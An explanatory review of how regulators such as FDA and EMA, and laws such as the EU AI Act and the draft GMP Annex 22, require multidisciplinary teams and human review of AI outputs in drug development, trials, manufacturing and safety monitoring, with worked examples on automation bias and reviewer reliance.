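# Multidisciplinary teams and human oversight of AI in drug development, regulation and clinical work

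## Where AI outputs meet human reviewers

Drug companies, hospitals that run clinical trials and regulatory agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict whether a compound will harm the liver, score biopsies, inspect vials on a filling line, sort reports of side effects and draft documents. In many of these uses, a qualified person reviews the AI output before anyone acts on it. This reviewer may be a clinician, a pathologist, a safety scientist, a quality officer in a factory or an assessor at a regulatory agency. The review protects patients only if the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, so studying human oversight largely means studying people and what they do when an output conflicts with their own judgment.

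The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew on more than 500 drug and biological submissions with AI components since 2016 when it drafted its guidance on the subject, FDA reported. In January 2026 it joined the European Medicines Agency (EMA), its counterpart in the European Union, in releasing ten principles for AI that generates evidence about medicines. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include human-centric design and multidisciplinary expertise, meaning a team whose members between them know the AI technology, the medical or manufacturing process, the data, the statistics and the rules. (Recent US texts may use "Super Intelligence" for the same technology, a term that FDA (2026) adopted under Executive Order 14434.)

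### A medicine's route to market, and the people along it

A new medicine goes through laboratory and animal tests, then trials in people. The company behind it, called the sponsor, then applies to a regulatory agency for approval. If the agency approves the medicine, commercial production and safety monitoring continue for as long as it is on sale. Strictly, a sponsor is whoever initiates a trial and takes responsibility for it, but FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) also uses the word for companies that file marketing applications.

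Legally backed good-practice rules, collectively called GxP, govern much of this work. The x stands for the field: good laboratory practice for nonclinical safety studies, good clinical practice for trials, good manufacturing practice for production and good pharmacovigilance practice for monitoring side effects. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) makes the sponsor, applicant or manufacturer responsible for ensuring that every model and dataset it uses meets these standards.

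AI toxicity predictions reach human reviewers early in drug development. Drug-induced liver injury is a major cause of trial failures, and current methods do not reliably predict the risk in humans, according to Reuters' *US FDA to review AI-based tool to predict drug-related liver damage* (2026). In June 2026 FDA accepted an AI "digital liver model" into a pilot programme for novel development tools. The software compares the chemical structure of a new small-molecule drug with those of older drugs whose liver risk is known. Acceptance is the first of three steps towards qualification, FDA's endorsement of a tool for a stated use. FDA expects the predictions to complement other evidence before phase I, when people first take the drug. The sponsor's toxicologists would weigh the prediction alongside that evidence. If they trusted a false all-clear, volunteers would take a toxic compound.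 A false alarm could lead the sponsor to abandon a useful drug, and probably nobody would discover the error.

Computer predictions of this kind are also gaining clearer regulatory recognition. In September 2026, FDA issued a rule that expressly counts computer modelling among nonclinical tests, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). The rule takes effect on February 4, 2027, unless FDA receives significant adverse comments and withdraws it.

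In trials, models can help select patients for a treatment, a dose or a level of care. FDA's draft guidance describes a hypothetical Drug A that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The sponsor now wants a model to estimate each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The person closest to the participants is the investigator, the physician who conducts the trial at a hospital or clinic and is responsible for their care there. But in FDA's example, the model alone determines who goes home. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment, while the opposite mistake would keep someone in hospital overnight unnecessarily.

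In December 2025 FDA qualified its first AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies for fat, inflammation and scarring in trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe fatty liver disease. According to FDA (2025), a pathologist reviews the whole slide image and the software's scores, accepts or rejects the scores, and remains fully responsible for the interpretation. One wrong score may matter little in a large trial, but a consistent error that pathologists let through could make an ineffective drug look effective or hide a real benefit.

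Once production starts, the quality unit takes charge. This is the department of a drug manufacturer that must approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. In another hypothetical case from FDA, a manufacturer sells Drug B, an injectable, in multidose vials and uses cameras and an AI model to check the fill level of every vial. If badly filled vials reach a ward, staff may be unable to withdraw the labelled amount, or may pool several vials to make up a single dose, and either can lead to a medication error. The manufacturer also independently measures a representative sample from each batch, so the product's release does not depend only on the automated check.

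After approval, patients and doctors report suspected side effects, and safety scientists at the company and the agency look for signals, meaning patterns across reports that point to a new risk. EMA expects AI to help classify the reports, score their severity and detect signals. It allows these models to keep learning while in use, which it does not accept in the pivotal trials that support an approval. The company that holds the marketing authorisation must still validate and monitor them. If the software scores a serious report as minor, the report may wait in a queue while other patients take the drug. Deswal (2026) reported in *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* that FDA has begun to run AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, on adverse event reports. The article appeared in a trade journal for medical devices, so these reports may not concern medicines.

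Language models now help to write and assess the documents that accompany every stage. For AI that drafts or translates product information, EMA asks for "close human supervision", because such models tend to produce text that is plausible but wrong or incomplete. Agency assessors judge whether the evidence supports approval. In June 2025, FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its own staff. Staff use it to summarise adverse events and speed up reviews of trial protocols, and version 4.0 added document generation and quantitative data analysis. The appeal is clear, as officials at a 2026 conference estimated that staff had spent about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026).

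FDA states in a press release that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of Elsa's output, but the agency's own account is weak evidence of what reviewers do in practice. Several employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa regularly cited studies that do not exist, as The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* recounts, and FDA's chief AI officer acknowledged that it can hallucinate. An assessor who missed an invented study could misjudge a drug's safety.

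### How people and software divide the work

Review arrangements differ in when the reviewer sees the AI output and whether the reviewer sees every case. FDA's device centre proposed a related scale for generative AI in August 2026. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes it as running from software that gives nondirective information to software that takes clinical action autonomously, with a separate scale for the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The paper concerns medical devices, but the same questions apply to software in drug development.

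The AIM-NASH procedure is human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person decides on each case after seeing the AI output. The pathologist has both the slide and the software's scores available before she decides. This is quick and makes a person responsible for every score, but it also makes her judgement hard to separate from the software's, since nobody knows what she would have concluded from the slide alone.

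Reversing the order solves that problem. Suppose the pathologist records her own score for scarring before she opens the software's score, then either keeps her answer or changes it. The trial then has a record of her unaided opinion and of any change she made afterward. However, a pathologist still has to read every biopsy in full, so the software saves little time.

When cases arrive by the thousand, an organisation may have a model sort them and send only some to a person. For example, a safety department might use software to rank incoming side-effect reports and have its scientists read only those above a certain score. The scientists can dismiss any false alarms they read, but a serious report that scores too low never reaches them. Setting the threshold is therefore a safety decision, and somebody has to check a sample of the reports below it.

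For text, a model usually writes the draft and a person approves it. For example, a quality officer corrects and signs an AI-written manufacturing procedure. That signature may cover dozens of claims, some easy to check and some not, and the officer also has to notice what the draft leaves out.

Other systems run continuously under a person's supervision. On the Drug B filling line, nobody could examine each vial as it passes, so an operator might watch the rate of rejected vials and stop the line when it drifts. EMA asks for a risk plan for all models, especially those without a human in the loop, and the plan must cover how to trigger and carry out a suspension of the model. EMA also suggests routinely sampling data for manual classification so that people can notice when performance declines.

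These arrangements often occur together. FDA's vial inspection example combines automated checks of every unit with human testing of a sample. A safety scientist who receives a pre-sorted report may also find an AI-written summary at the top.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

For a single case with a known correct answer, over-reliance means that a reviewer accepts a wrong AI output, and under-reliance means that they reject a correct one. An override is any decision to reject or change the output, whether or not that decision is right.

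| | AI output is correct | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| Reviewer overrides it | Under-reliance | Justified override |

Even a justified override can end badly, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

In an invented example, a model is correct in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who accepts every output never under-relies on the model but lets all five errors through. A second reviewer, who overrides all five errors and ten correct outputs, never over-relies on it, but ten cases where the model was correct now depend on her own judgement. Which reviewer serves patients better depends on how good the second reviewer's own answers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Agreement and override rates are easy to collect, but neither is enough to settle this. The accuracy of the human–AI pair, meaning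 the reviewer and the model measured as one system, depends on how often the model is correct and on what the reviewer does in each column of the table.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over one's own judgement or other evidence. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes it as a tendency to over-rely on automation, particularly under time pressure or a high workload. Observers can count instances of over-reliance, but automation bias is a proposed cause of them. A pathologist who accepts a wrong score may have deferred to the software, or she may have misread the slide in the same way and would have made the mistake without any help. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how she or comparable pathologists judge the same slide unaided.

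AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. A reviewer who rarely sees errors may gradually stop looking for them. AHRQ also points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may achieve this by checking the outputs less carefully.

Regulators use "over-reliance" more broadly than experimenters do. Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, applied it to firms that treat AI as "a substitute for human expert judgment, regulatory knowledge, or quality oversight", as quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). In that sense, a firm that skips the review over-relies on AI even if the document is correct, though experimenters would count no error. Both meanings are reasonable,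 but a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Reviewers can also fail without accepting a wrong statement. Automation researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. An operator on a filling line makes an error of commission by discarding a good vial that the cameras wrongly flagged as underfilled, and an error of omission by never looking at a badly filled vial because the cameras raised no alarm.

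In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to generate specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. FDA faulted the firm for failing to review these documents properly, a failure that can lead people to act on wrong outputs. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that when investigators found gaps in process validation (the demonstration that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the required quality), company representatives said the AI had not flagged the requirement. Checking a draft line by line is not enough to catch such an omission, because the missing requirement is not in the draft, so a reviewer has to know the rules independently of the software.

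### Why experiments on clinicians serve as evidence about other reviewers

Much of the experimental evidence comes from clinics, where experiments are easier to run. In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI. Each judgement is short, so one participant can make many, and a biopsy or later diagnosis can often provide the correct answer. Researchers can also plant wrong outputs and count how many clinicians accept them. An equivalent experiment on drug applications would require assessors to judge whole dossiers twice. That work is largely confidential, and the correct decision may stay in dispute for years.

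There is also a substantive argument for comparing radiologists, safety scientists and agency assessors. All are trained professionals who receive plausible outputs, often with little view of how the software produced them, and are responsible for what follows. AHRQ makes a similar inference when it applies decades of research on human–automation interaction to clinicians. If automation bias stems from general features of attention and workload, there is no obvious reason why hospital staff would be exempt.

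Clinicians and regulatory assessors work under different conditions, most plainly in the time they have per case. A clinician may give an image a few minutes. FDA has six to ten months to decide on an application, according to Reuters' *US FDA launches AI tool to reduce time taken for scientific reviews* (2025), which leaves far more time for second thoughts and for consulting colleagues. But an application is enormous, and the time for any one claim in it can be very short. When FDA launched its AI tool Elsa, the agency's commissioner quoted a reviewer whose task had shrunk from two or three days to six minutes, RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa* (2025) reported. The anecdote does not show how much of the saved time went into checking the result. If very little did, the assessor's situation is closer to that of a busy clinician than the statutory deadline suggests.

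Reviewers also differ in the feedback they get. Clinicians sometimes learn within days whether a diagnosis was right, and can adjust their trust in the software. A toxicologist who drops a compound because of a prediction never sees what it would have done in people. An assessor may wait years for a rare side effect to appear, and by then many other people and documents will have shaped the decision. Toxicologists and assessors therefore have less chance to discover that they trust a tool too much or too little, so experiments with clinicians could understate the difficulty these reviewers face.

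The comparison is weakest for the type of output being reviewed. Reader studies typically use a score, a label or a mark on an image, which the reviewer can accept or override as a whole. An AI summary of a safety database contains several claims from different sources, and a reviewer may correct some, overlook errors in others and fail to notice that one is missing. Experiments on scores are therefore more informative about a pathologist in a MASH trial, who does nearly the same task as a pathologist in a clinic, than about an assessor checking a drafted summary or a quality officer checking a drafted procedure.

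## What regulators require and the reasons they give

Regulators have published several texts that call for multidisciplinary teams and human review of AI, but few are binding on drug developers. The best known is a set of ten principles, only a few pages long, that FDA and EMA released on January 14, 2026.

### The ten principles of January 2026

FDA and EMA explain each principle in one or two sentences. In condensed form, they expect the following of developers:

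| | Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centric by design | Align development and use with ethical and human-centric values |
| 2 | Risk-based approach | Match validation, risk mitigation and oversight to the context of use and the model's risk |
| 3 | Adherence to standards | Follow legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards, including GxP |
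| 4 | Clear context of use | Define the role and scope of the model |
| 5 | Multidisciplinary expertise | Bring in expertise on the AI technology and on its context of use, throughout the life cycle |
| 6 | Data governance and documentation | Record data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions, and protect sensitive data |
| 7 | Model design and development practices | Follow good software engineering, use suitable data, and consider interpretability, explainability and predictive performance |
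| 8 | Risk-based performance assessment | Evaluate the complete system, including human–AI interactions |
| 9 | Life cycle management | Monitor the model on a schedule, re-evaluate it periodically and deal with problems |
| 10 | Clear, essential information | Tell users and patients in plain language what the model is for, how well it performs and where its limits lie |

The full text of principle 1 is vague: "The development and use of AI technologies align with ethical and human-centric values." The agencies do not define those values, and they mention neither a reviewer nor testing with users, although the heading suggests a requirement for usable software or a person in charge. Human-centred design is a different and far more concrete practice, in which developers design a system around its users' tasks, abilities and likely errors and test it with them. A sponsor could adopt a sound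 ethics policy, satisfy the wording of principle 1, and still give pathologists a screen on which they regularly misread the score.

Some commentators read more into the text than it contains. *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, an article on the Polish news site Infor.pl, groups the first three principles as ones that keep AI under human control. The agencies' closest wording is "oversight" in principle 2, and they make the amount of oversight depend on risk.

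Principle 5 is clearer. The expertise has to cover both the AI technology and its context of use throughout the life cycle, so a team of only data scientists or only physicians is not enough. A sponsor that consults a liver specialist about the training data and then leaves the model to its engineers also falls short, because people go on using, updating and maintaining the model for years. But the agencies list no professions, and they ask for expertise rather than a team. They don't say whether an occasional consultant would be enough, or who decides when the toxicologist and the data scientist disagree.

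Principle 8 bears most directly on human review. The agencies want developers to assess the complete system, including human–AI interactions, and they treat tests of the model's predictive performance as support for that assessment. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 biopsies with severe scarring, and a pathologist working alone would miss 10 different ones. If she corrects all the model's errors and lets it correct hers, the pair misses none. If she always defers to it, the pair misses 10. If she follows it only where it is wrong, the pair misses 20. In all three cases, a test of the model alone would show that it finds 90 of the 100.

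The agencies do not say how to measure the interaction, how many reviewers to test or what result would be good enough. FDA's 2025 draft guidance gives developers more of a procedure, with a seven-step framework for judging a model's credibility.

The principles are not binding either. FDA presents them as something developers "can consider", and EMA calls them "broad guidance". *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, describes adoption as currently voluntary but advises companies to compare their practices with the principles because later guidance may build on them. Ignoring principle 5 does not by itself break a rule, but a sponsor's existing GxP duties still apply. FDA did not need an AI-specific rule to send the manufacturer Purolea a warning letter about AI-written documents in April 2026.

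### Where the two ideas came from

Both ideas were already in a set of principles for medical devices. In October 2021 FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published principles of good machine learning practice, listed in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The earlier list closely resembles the later one. Both have ten items, and both sets of regulators write that they want to "lay the foundation" for good practice and invite standards bodies to work out the rest.

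Multidisciplinary expertise is the first principle in the 2021 list. The regulators' reason is that a thorough understanding of how a model will fit into clinical work, and of its benefits and risks for patients, can help make a device safe, effective and useful. Under the seventh principle, developers of models with a "human in the loop" should address human factors, meaning how people's abilities and limits affect their use of a system, and whether people can interpret the output. MHRA and its partners emphasise the performance of the "Human-AI team" over that of the model alone. Their principle on testing also includes use by this team among the conditions that a test plan should consider.

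The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national device regulators, finalised its own version in January 2025. In *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, Al-Faruque (2026) says the drug principles resemble these earlier device texts.

A clinician usually sees a device's output, whereas a model in drug development may feed a statistical analysis without any clinician seeing the model's output separately. The drug principles therefore refer to "context of use" instead of clinical workflow, and principle 8 covers human–AI interactions in general, whether or not there is a human in the loop. The drug version is broader, but it drops the explanation of why a mixed team is worth having.

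EMA's own reflection paper, from September 2024, sets out the agency's "current thinking", according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, and is more specific than the joint principles in several places. It classifies uses by "high patient risk", where a system affects patients' safety, and "high regulatory impact", where it substantially influences a regulator's decision. The greater the patient risk or regulatory impact, the more closely EMA will examine the use.

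The human-centric approach in EMA's reflection paper includes specific tasks. If a tool interacts directly with users or patients, EMA wants its evaluation to include the outcomes and experiences they report. Developers should analyse the likely impact early in planning, and legal and ethical experts should join every project near its start. EMA also recommends the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which begin with human agency and oversight. When a model guides the choice of patients or doses for an approved medicine, prescribers should receive guidance they can critically assess and a fallback treatment strategy in case the technology fails.

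EMA asks all organisations to "reciprocally integrate" data science with medicines development, manufacturing and safety monitoring. This implies that statisticians and physicians have to understand the model, and that data scientists have to understand rules that EMA says may be stricter than standard practice in their own field.

The EU is still preparing more detailed guidance. Regulators and industry representatives discussed guidance on AI in clinical development at a meeting on October 5, 2026, according to the Dutch trade publication ICT&health. The forum where they met exchanges information and imposes no new binding requirements. EMA researchers have also published a paper on what regulators still need to study about AI across a medicine's life cycle, according to RAPS's *EMA researchers share regulatory research priorities for AI across the lifecycle*.

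### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
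- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have a matching duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Reviewers need authority because they cannot act as a safeguard if they can see that a score is wrong but are not allowed to change it.

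Laws rarely name a psychological bias, as the Act does. But the Act requires only awareness of the bias, and a provider could plausibly meet that requirement with a warning in the manual and a training module. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs. Principle 8, which is voluntary, goes further in this respect than the binding law.

Much of drug development also falls outside Article 14. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A toxicity model that a company builds only to study its own compounds fits that description well. A general-purpose language model that the company buys to draft trial documents does not, because its maker did not develop it solely for research.

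Even without the exemption, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, and AI for listed uses in areas such as employment and access to essential services. Medicines legislation is not among the product laws that trigger the high-risk category, and drug development is not a listed use. Software that inspects vials or sorts side-effect reports is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk, but a biopsy-scoring tool might if it is also a medical device.

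The duties have also been postponed. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, with staggered dates for its provisions. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

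### Evidence for payers, and software for clinicians

Some of the most concrete demands come from bodies that do not license medicines. After a drug is approved, health systems rely on a health technology assessment, an evaluation of its benefits and costs, to decide whether to pay for it. Canada's Drug Agency conducts these assessments and advises the country's health system leaders. The law firm Smart & Biggar reports that in July 2026 the agency published guidance on AI that extracts variables from unstructured records, such as doctors' notes, to produce real-world evidence, which comes from routine care rather than trials.

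Canada's Drug Agency wants established methods that people can explain, including having a person extract data from records, to remain the primary approach instead of AI wherever they give robust results. McCool, in *Canada’s Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, reports that the agency wants active oversight throughout the work, and explicitly not a "cursory sign off" at the end. According to Mondaq, a company must also report how often reviewers agreed, how it settled their disagreements and what qualified them for the task. Assessors can use this information to judge whether the review was serious. FDA and EMA ask for nothing comparable in their ten principles.

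The Canadian agency considers it higher risk when a company uses AI to estimate whether one treatment works better than another. It expects the company to run sensitivity analyses, which test whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions, and to compare the results with those of other methods and with clinical evidence.

Canada adapted its guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which does similar work in England. NICE's position is that AI should augment human involvement, not replace it. It has had few disclosed cases to apply this to. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* counts disclosed AI use in 3 of 1,391 NICE documents, one for screening studies, one for literature searches and one for processing text. The low count could mean that companies seldom use AI in these submissions or that they seldom disclose it.

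The EU addresses disclosure of AI use in its joint clinical assessments, in which member states evaluate a new medicine together. Companies may use AI to prepare the dossier, but Arnold & Porter note that the legal and methodological requirements stay the same. Becaris Publishing reports that companies should also record their prompts and provide them on request.

US law treats human review differently, as one condition for exempting clinical decision support software from FDA's device rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device, provided, among other conditions, that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when the software gives a single answer or when the clinician has to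 act urgently. FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, relaxing its position on single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The EU Act requires oversight of a system because of the risk it poses. Under the US rule, software falls outside regulation partly because clinicians have the opportunity for review, although nobody has to show that they use it. The MHRA puts more weight on the kind of output. Under its 2026 guidance on software that listens to consultations, a product that formats the conversation for a clinician to review, edit and confirm is not a medical device, while one that suggests diagnoses is.

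### The reasons behind the requirements

The main argument for mixed teams is that only someone with domain knowledge would notice certain errors. The regulators come close to saying this in the 2021 device principles, where they argue that understanding clinical work makes devices safer. They give no reason for principle 5 in the joint principles of 2026.

EMA's reflection paper contains better material to support the argument for mixed teams, although EMA presents the material only as technical advice. One example is the word "validation". In machine learning, developers use validation data to choose and tune a model, then evaluate the finished model once on separate test data. In medicines development, the word usually means showing that something is fit for its purpose. A data scientist who reports good validation results may therefore mislead clinical colleagues without noticing.

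Another example is data leakage, in which information from the test data enters development and makes a model look better than it is. EMA lists some sources that are hard to spot, including unknown overlaps between clinical databases and features that a sponsor's study protocols share. For instance, patients from one trial might join a follow-up study under new identification numbers. A data scientist would see different people in the two tables, but a trial manager who remembers the recruitment plan would know that the patients overlap and that the test was therefore not independent.

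Software can misread medical notes in similar ways. Under the Canadian guidance, companies should explain how their software handles negation, timing and ambiguous terms. A program that finds "stroke" in a note has to determine whether the patient had one last week, the patient's mother had one, or the doctor ruled it out. These difficulties make it plausible that domain experts catch errors that others miss. But neither the device principles nor the joint principles cite a study that compares mixed teams with other teams, so it is unclear how many more errors mixed teams catch.

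Regulators explicitly cite legal accountability as a reason for their requirements. Canada's Drug Agency holds companies accountable for the evidence they submit, much as EMA does for the models they use. *The future of AI regulation in drug development*, a scholarly comparison of the US and EU approaches, also identifies this explicit assignment of responsibility as a feature of EMA's framework. Assigning responsibility doesn't require experimental support because it is a decision about who answers for a mistake.

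Accountability is a weaker argument for human review than it first appears. EMA usually holds a company responsible, and a company can answer for an automated process as well as for a manual one. EMA also accepts that some models will run without a human in the loop. It is an inference that accountability requires someone to check each output. A named reviewer makes it easier to find out who approved what, but whether she also prevents errors depends on how well she can detect them. Critics of oversight rules argue that her signature may only give false assurance.

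Patients' rights figure mainly in European texts. The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. EMA invokes the EU's rules on non-discrimination and data protection, and tells developers to consider collecting extra data on rare populations so that a model does not serve them badly. The joint principles refer to ethical values without naming a source, but Infor.pl traces them to the EU's trustworthy AI guidelines and to earlier standards of fundamental rights and bioethics. That reading is well founded for EMA, whose reflection paper cites the same guidelines, but it is conjecture for FDA. The argument from patients' rights is moral and legal, and the texts present it that way, without evidence that human review leads to fairer results.

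EMA itself also gives weak explainability as a reason. It is hard to see how models with very many parameters reach an output, and EMA regards this as a new source of risk to patients and trial results. It prefers transparent models but accepts an opaque one if developers can substantiate that transparent models perform poorly or are not robust. EMA then advises developers to add methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output, or, for images, a map of the regions that influenced the model. It cites no study with this advice showing that these methods help reviewers catch errors.

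The opacity that makes human review desirable can also make it hard to carry out when the reviewer has no independent evidence. If nobody can see why a model gave a liver biopsy a low score for scarring, it seems prudent to have a pathologist look at the slide, and she can judge the scarring for herself. A toxicologist checking a prediction about a new compound may have no such evidence. The US condition on clinical software reflects this problem by requiring that clinicians be able to examine the basis of a recommendation.

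Regulators ask for expertise throughout the life cycle because data change. A model's performance can decline after deployment when the patients, the equipment or the way staff record information changes, a process known as drift. The 2021 device principles, the reflection paper and the joint principles all name drift as a reason, again without citing studies. EMA adds that developers should test whether performance holds across calendar time and, in high-risk uses, re-evaluate the system after any non-trivial change to the supporting software or hardware.

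Monitoring can show that a figure has changed, but finding out why usually takes someone who knows the setting. If a biopsy model's estimates of scarring suddenly rise, the patients may be sicker or the laboratory may have started using a new stain, and the laboratory's staff are most likely to know which.

The reason most relevant to reviewers is that people may stop checking AI outputs, and regulators treat this risk unevenly. Article 14 names automation bias, while the joint principles refer only to human–AI interactions. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* lists reduced human oversight among the risks of AI, alongside algorithmic bias and cybersecurity, and cites two publications for the whole list. NICE gives more support than the other texts, but only for the claim that the risk exists. None of these regulators cites an experiment showing that the oversight it asks for reduces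 the number of wrong outputs people accept.

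## Human approval in drug manufacturing

The ten principles of January 2026 do not specify who on a team is responsible for what. Regulators have come closest to settling that question in drug manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a six-page draft on artificial intelligence that would join the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). EMA's working group of inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators well beyond the EU. According to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025), the group was revising Annex 11, the existing text on computerised systems, when it decided to give AI its own annex. Companies that export to the EU are expected to meet its GMP rules wherever their factories are, so the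 annex would also affect manufacturers outside Europe.

The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always return the same output for the same input. A camera system that checks fill levels can meet both conditions, so FDA's hypothetical filling line for Drug B can illustrate what the clauses would require.

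### Duties before the model goes into use

Clause 2.1 calls for "close cooperation between all relevant parties", from the choice of algorithm through training and testing to operation. These parties are process subject matter experts (the people who know the manufacturing process), quality assurance, data scientists, IT staff and consultants. They all need adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and a suitable level of access. On the filling line, an engineer might know that foam hides the true fill level for a few seconds, which a data scientist looking at thousands of images could easily miss.

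Under clause 6, however, staff who have seen the test data should not help train the same model. If a firm is too small to separate testing staff from training staff, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who has not. A process expert who picks the test vials therefore cannot freely advise on the training images, and a firm with only one such expert has to decide early whether it needs her more for testing or for training.

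The process expert is also responsible for the description of the model's intended use (clause 3.1). The description must characterise the data the model will receive, including rare variations, and identify limitations and possible erroneous or biased inputs. For Drug B, that could mean covering every vial size, every shade of liquid and the dimming of an old lamp. The firm must document and approve the description before acceptance testing begins. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a compliance consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online, takes this to mean that the expert approves the description. The draft itself makes the expert responsible for the description's adequacy but does not name an approver.

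Clause 4.2 likewise makes the process expert responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, the scores that the model must reach, and the firm approves them before the test. Suppose the expert requires the model to catch 98% of underfilled vials and it catches 96%. The firm then has to document, investigate and justify the failure, and can't simply accept 96% after the fact. The criteria may differ between subgroups, so the expert could set a stricter one for underfilled vials than for overfilled ones.

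Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", also requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A firm therefore has to know how well its people did the job. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this, though he cites no survey and "most" is his own estimate. A firm without the figure would first have to test its own inspectors, and that may turn out to be the clause's most useful effect.

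A model can also score well by relying on irrelevant features. If every underfilled vial in the data was recorded in low light, the model may have learned to recognise the light instead of the underfilling. Clause 8 therefore requires the system to record which features contributed to its decisions during testing, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Clause 8.2 requires a review of those features as part of approving the test results, but does not specify who carries it out. The review applies to testing, and the clause does not require the system to show operators on the line a heat map for the vial they are inspecting.

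Under Clause 9.2, a firm needs a suitable confidence threshold and should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess when confidence is very low. The clause does not specify what happens next. Pharmaceutical Online assumes that these cases go to a person, which is the obvious arrangement. This focuses human attention on the low-confidence vials but does nothing about those that the model misjudges with high confidence.

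### Less testing in exchange for a monitored person

Two clauses allow for less effort in testing a model that only informs a human operator's decision, but they add other requirements. Under clause 3.3, the description of the intended use must include the operator's responsibility, and the firm must monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm must keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm tested the model, this may mean reviewing or testing every output according to a procedure.

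Drapeau writes that the less assurance a firm has about the model, the more it needs about the human reviewer. Pharmaceutical Online calls this a trade and considers assurance about the reviewer harder to establish, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

Both clauses apply only when a firm has reduced its testing, so neither requires it to monitor an operator who makes the decision with a fully tested model. The risk of complacency is greatest with highly reliable systems, so testing a model well does not remove the need to monitor its operator. Ordinary GMP rules on training would still apply, but they do not cover how operators respond to a model.

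"Consistent performance" is also an odd thing to monitor, because an operator who accepts every output is perfectly consistent. Her records would be complete and her training up to date, but she would be adding no oversight.

The argument for the exchange seems to be that the person was already making the decision before the model was introduced. If she could do the job alone, a mediocre model should do little harm, since she can ignore its advice. That holds only if she still uses her own judgement. If she defers to the model and it was poorly tested, the process is worse than it was without one.

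An invented example shows how much depends on the operator. Suppose inspectors of Drug B used to miss 5 of every 100 underfilled vials. The manufacturer then installs a model after only light testing, and an operator decides on each vial after seeing the model's verdict. No one knows that the model misses 20 of every 100 underfilled vials. To match the old process, the operator has to catch 15 of those 20, or 75%. If she catches only half, she approves 10 of every 100 underfilled vials, and twice as many reach hospital wards as before.

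More generally, if the old process missed a share *b* of bad vials and the model misses a larger share *m*, the operator must catch at least 1 − *b*/*m* of the model's misses to match the old process. She must catch more if she also overrules some of the model's correct rejections. After light testing, the firm has only a rough idea of *m*, so it can't say how good the operator has to be. If it also hasn't measured how well she performs, it has no grounds for calling the exchange fair.

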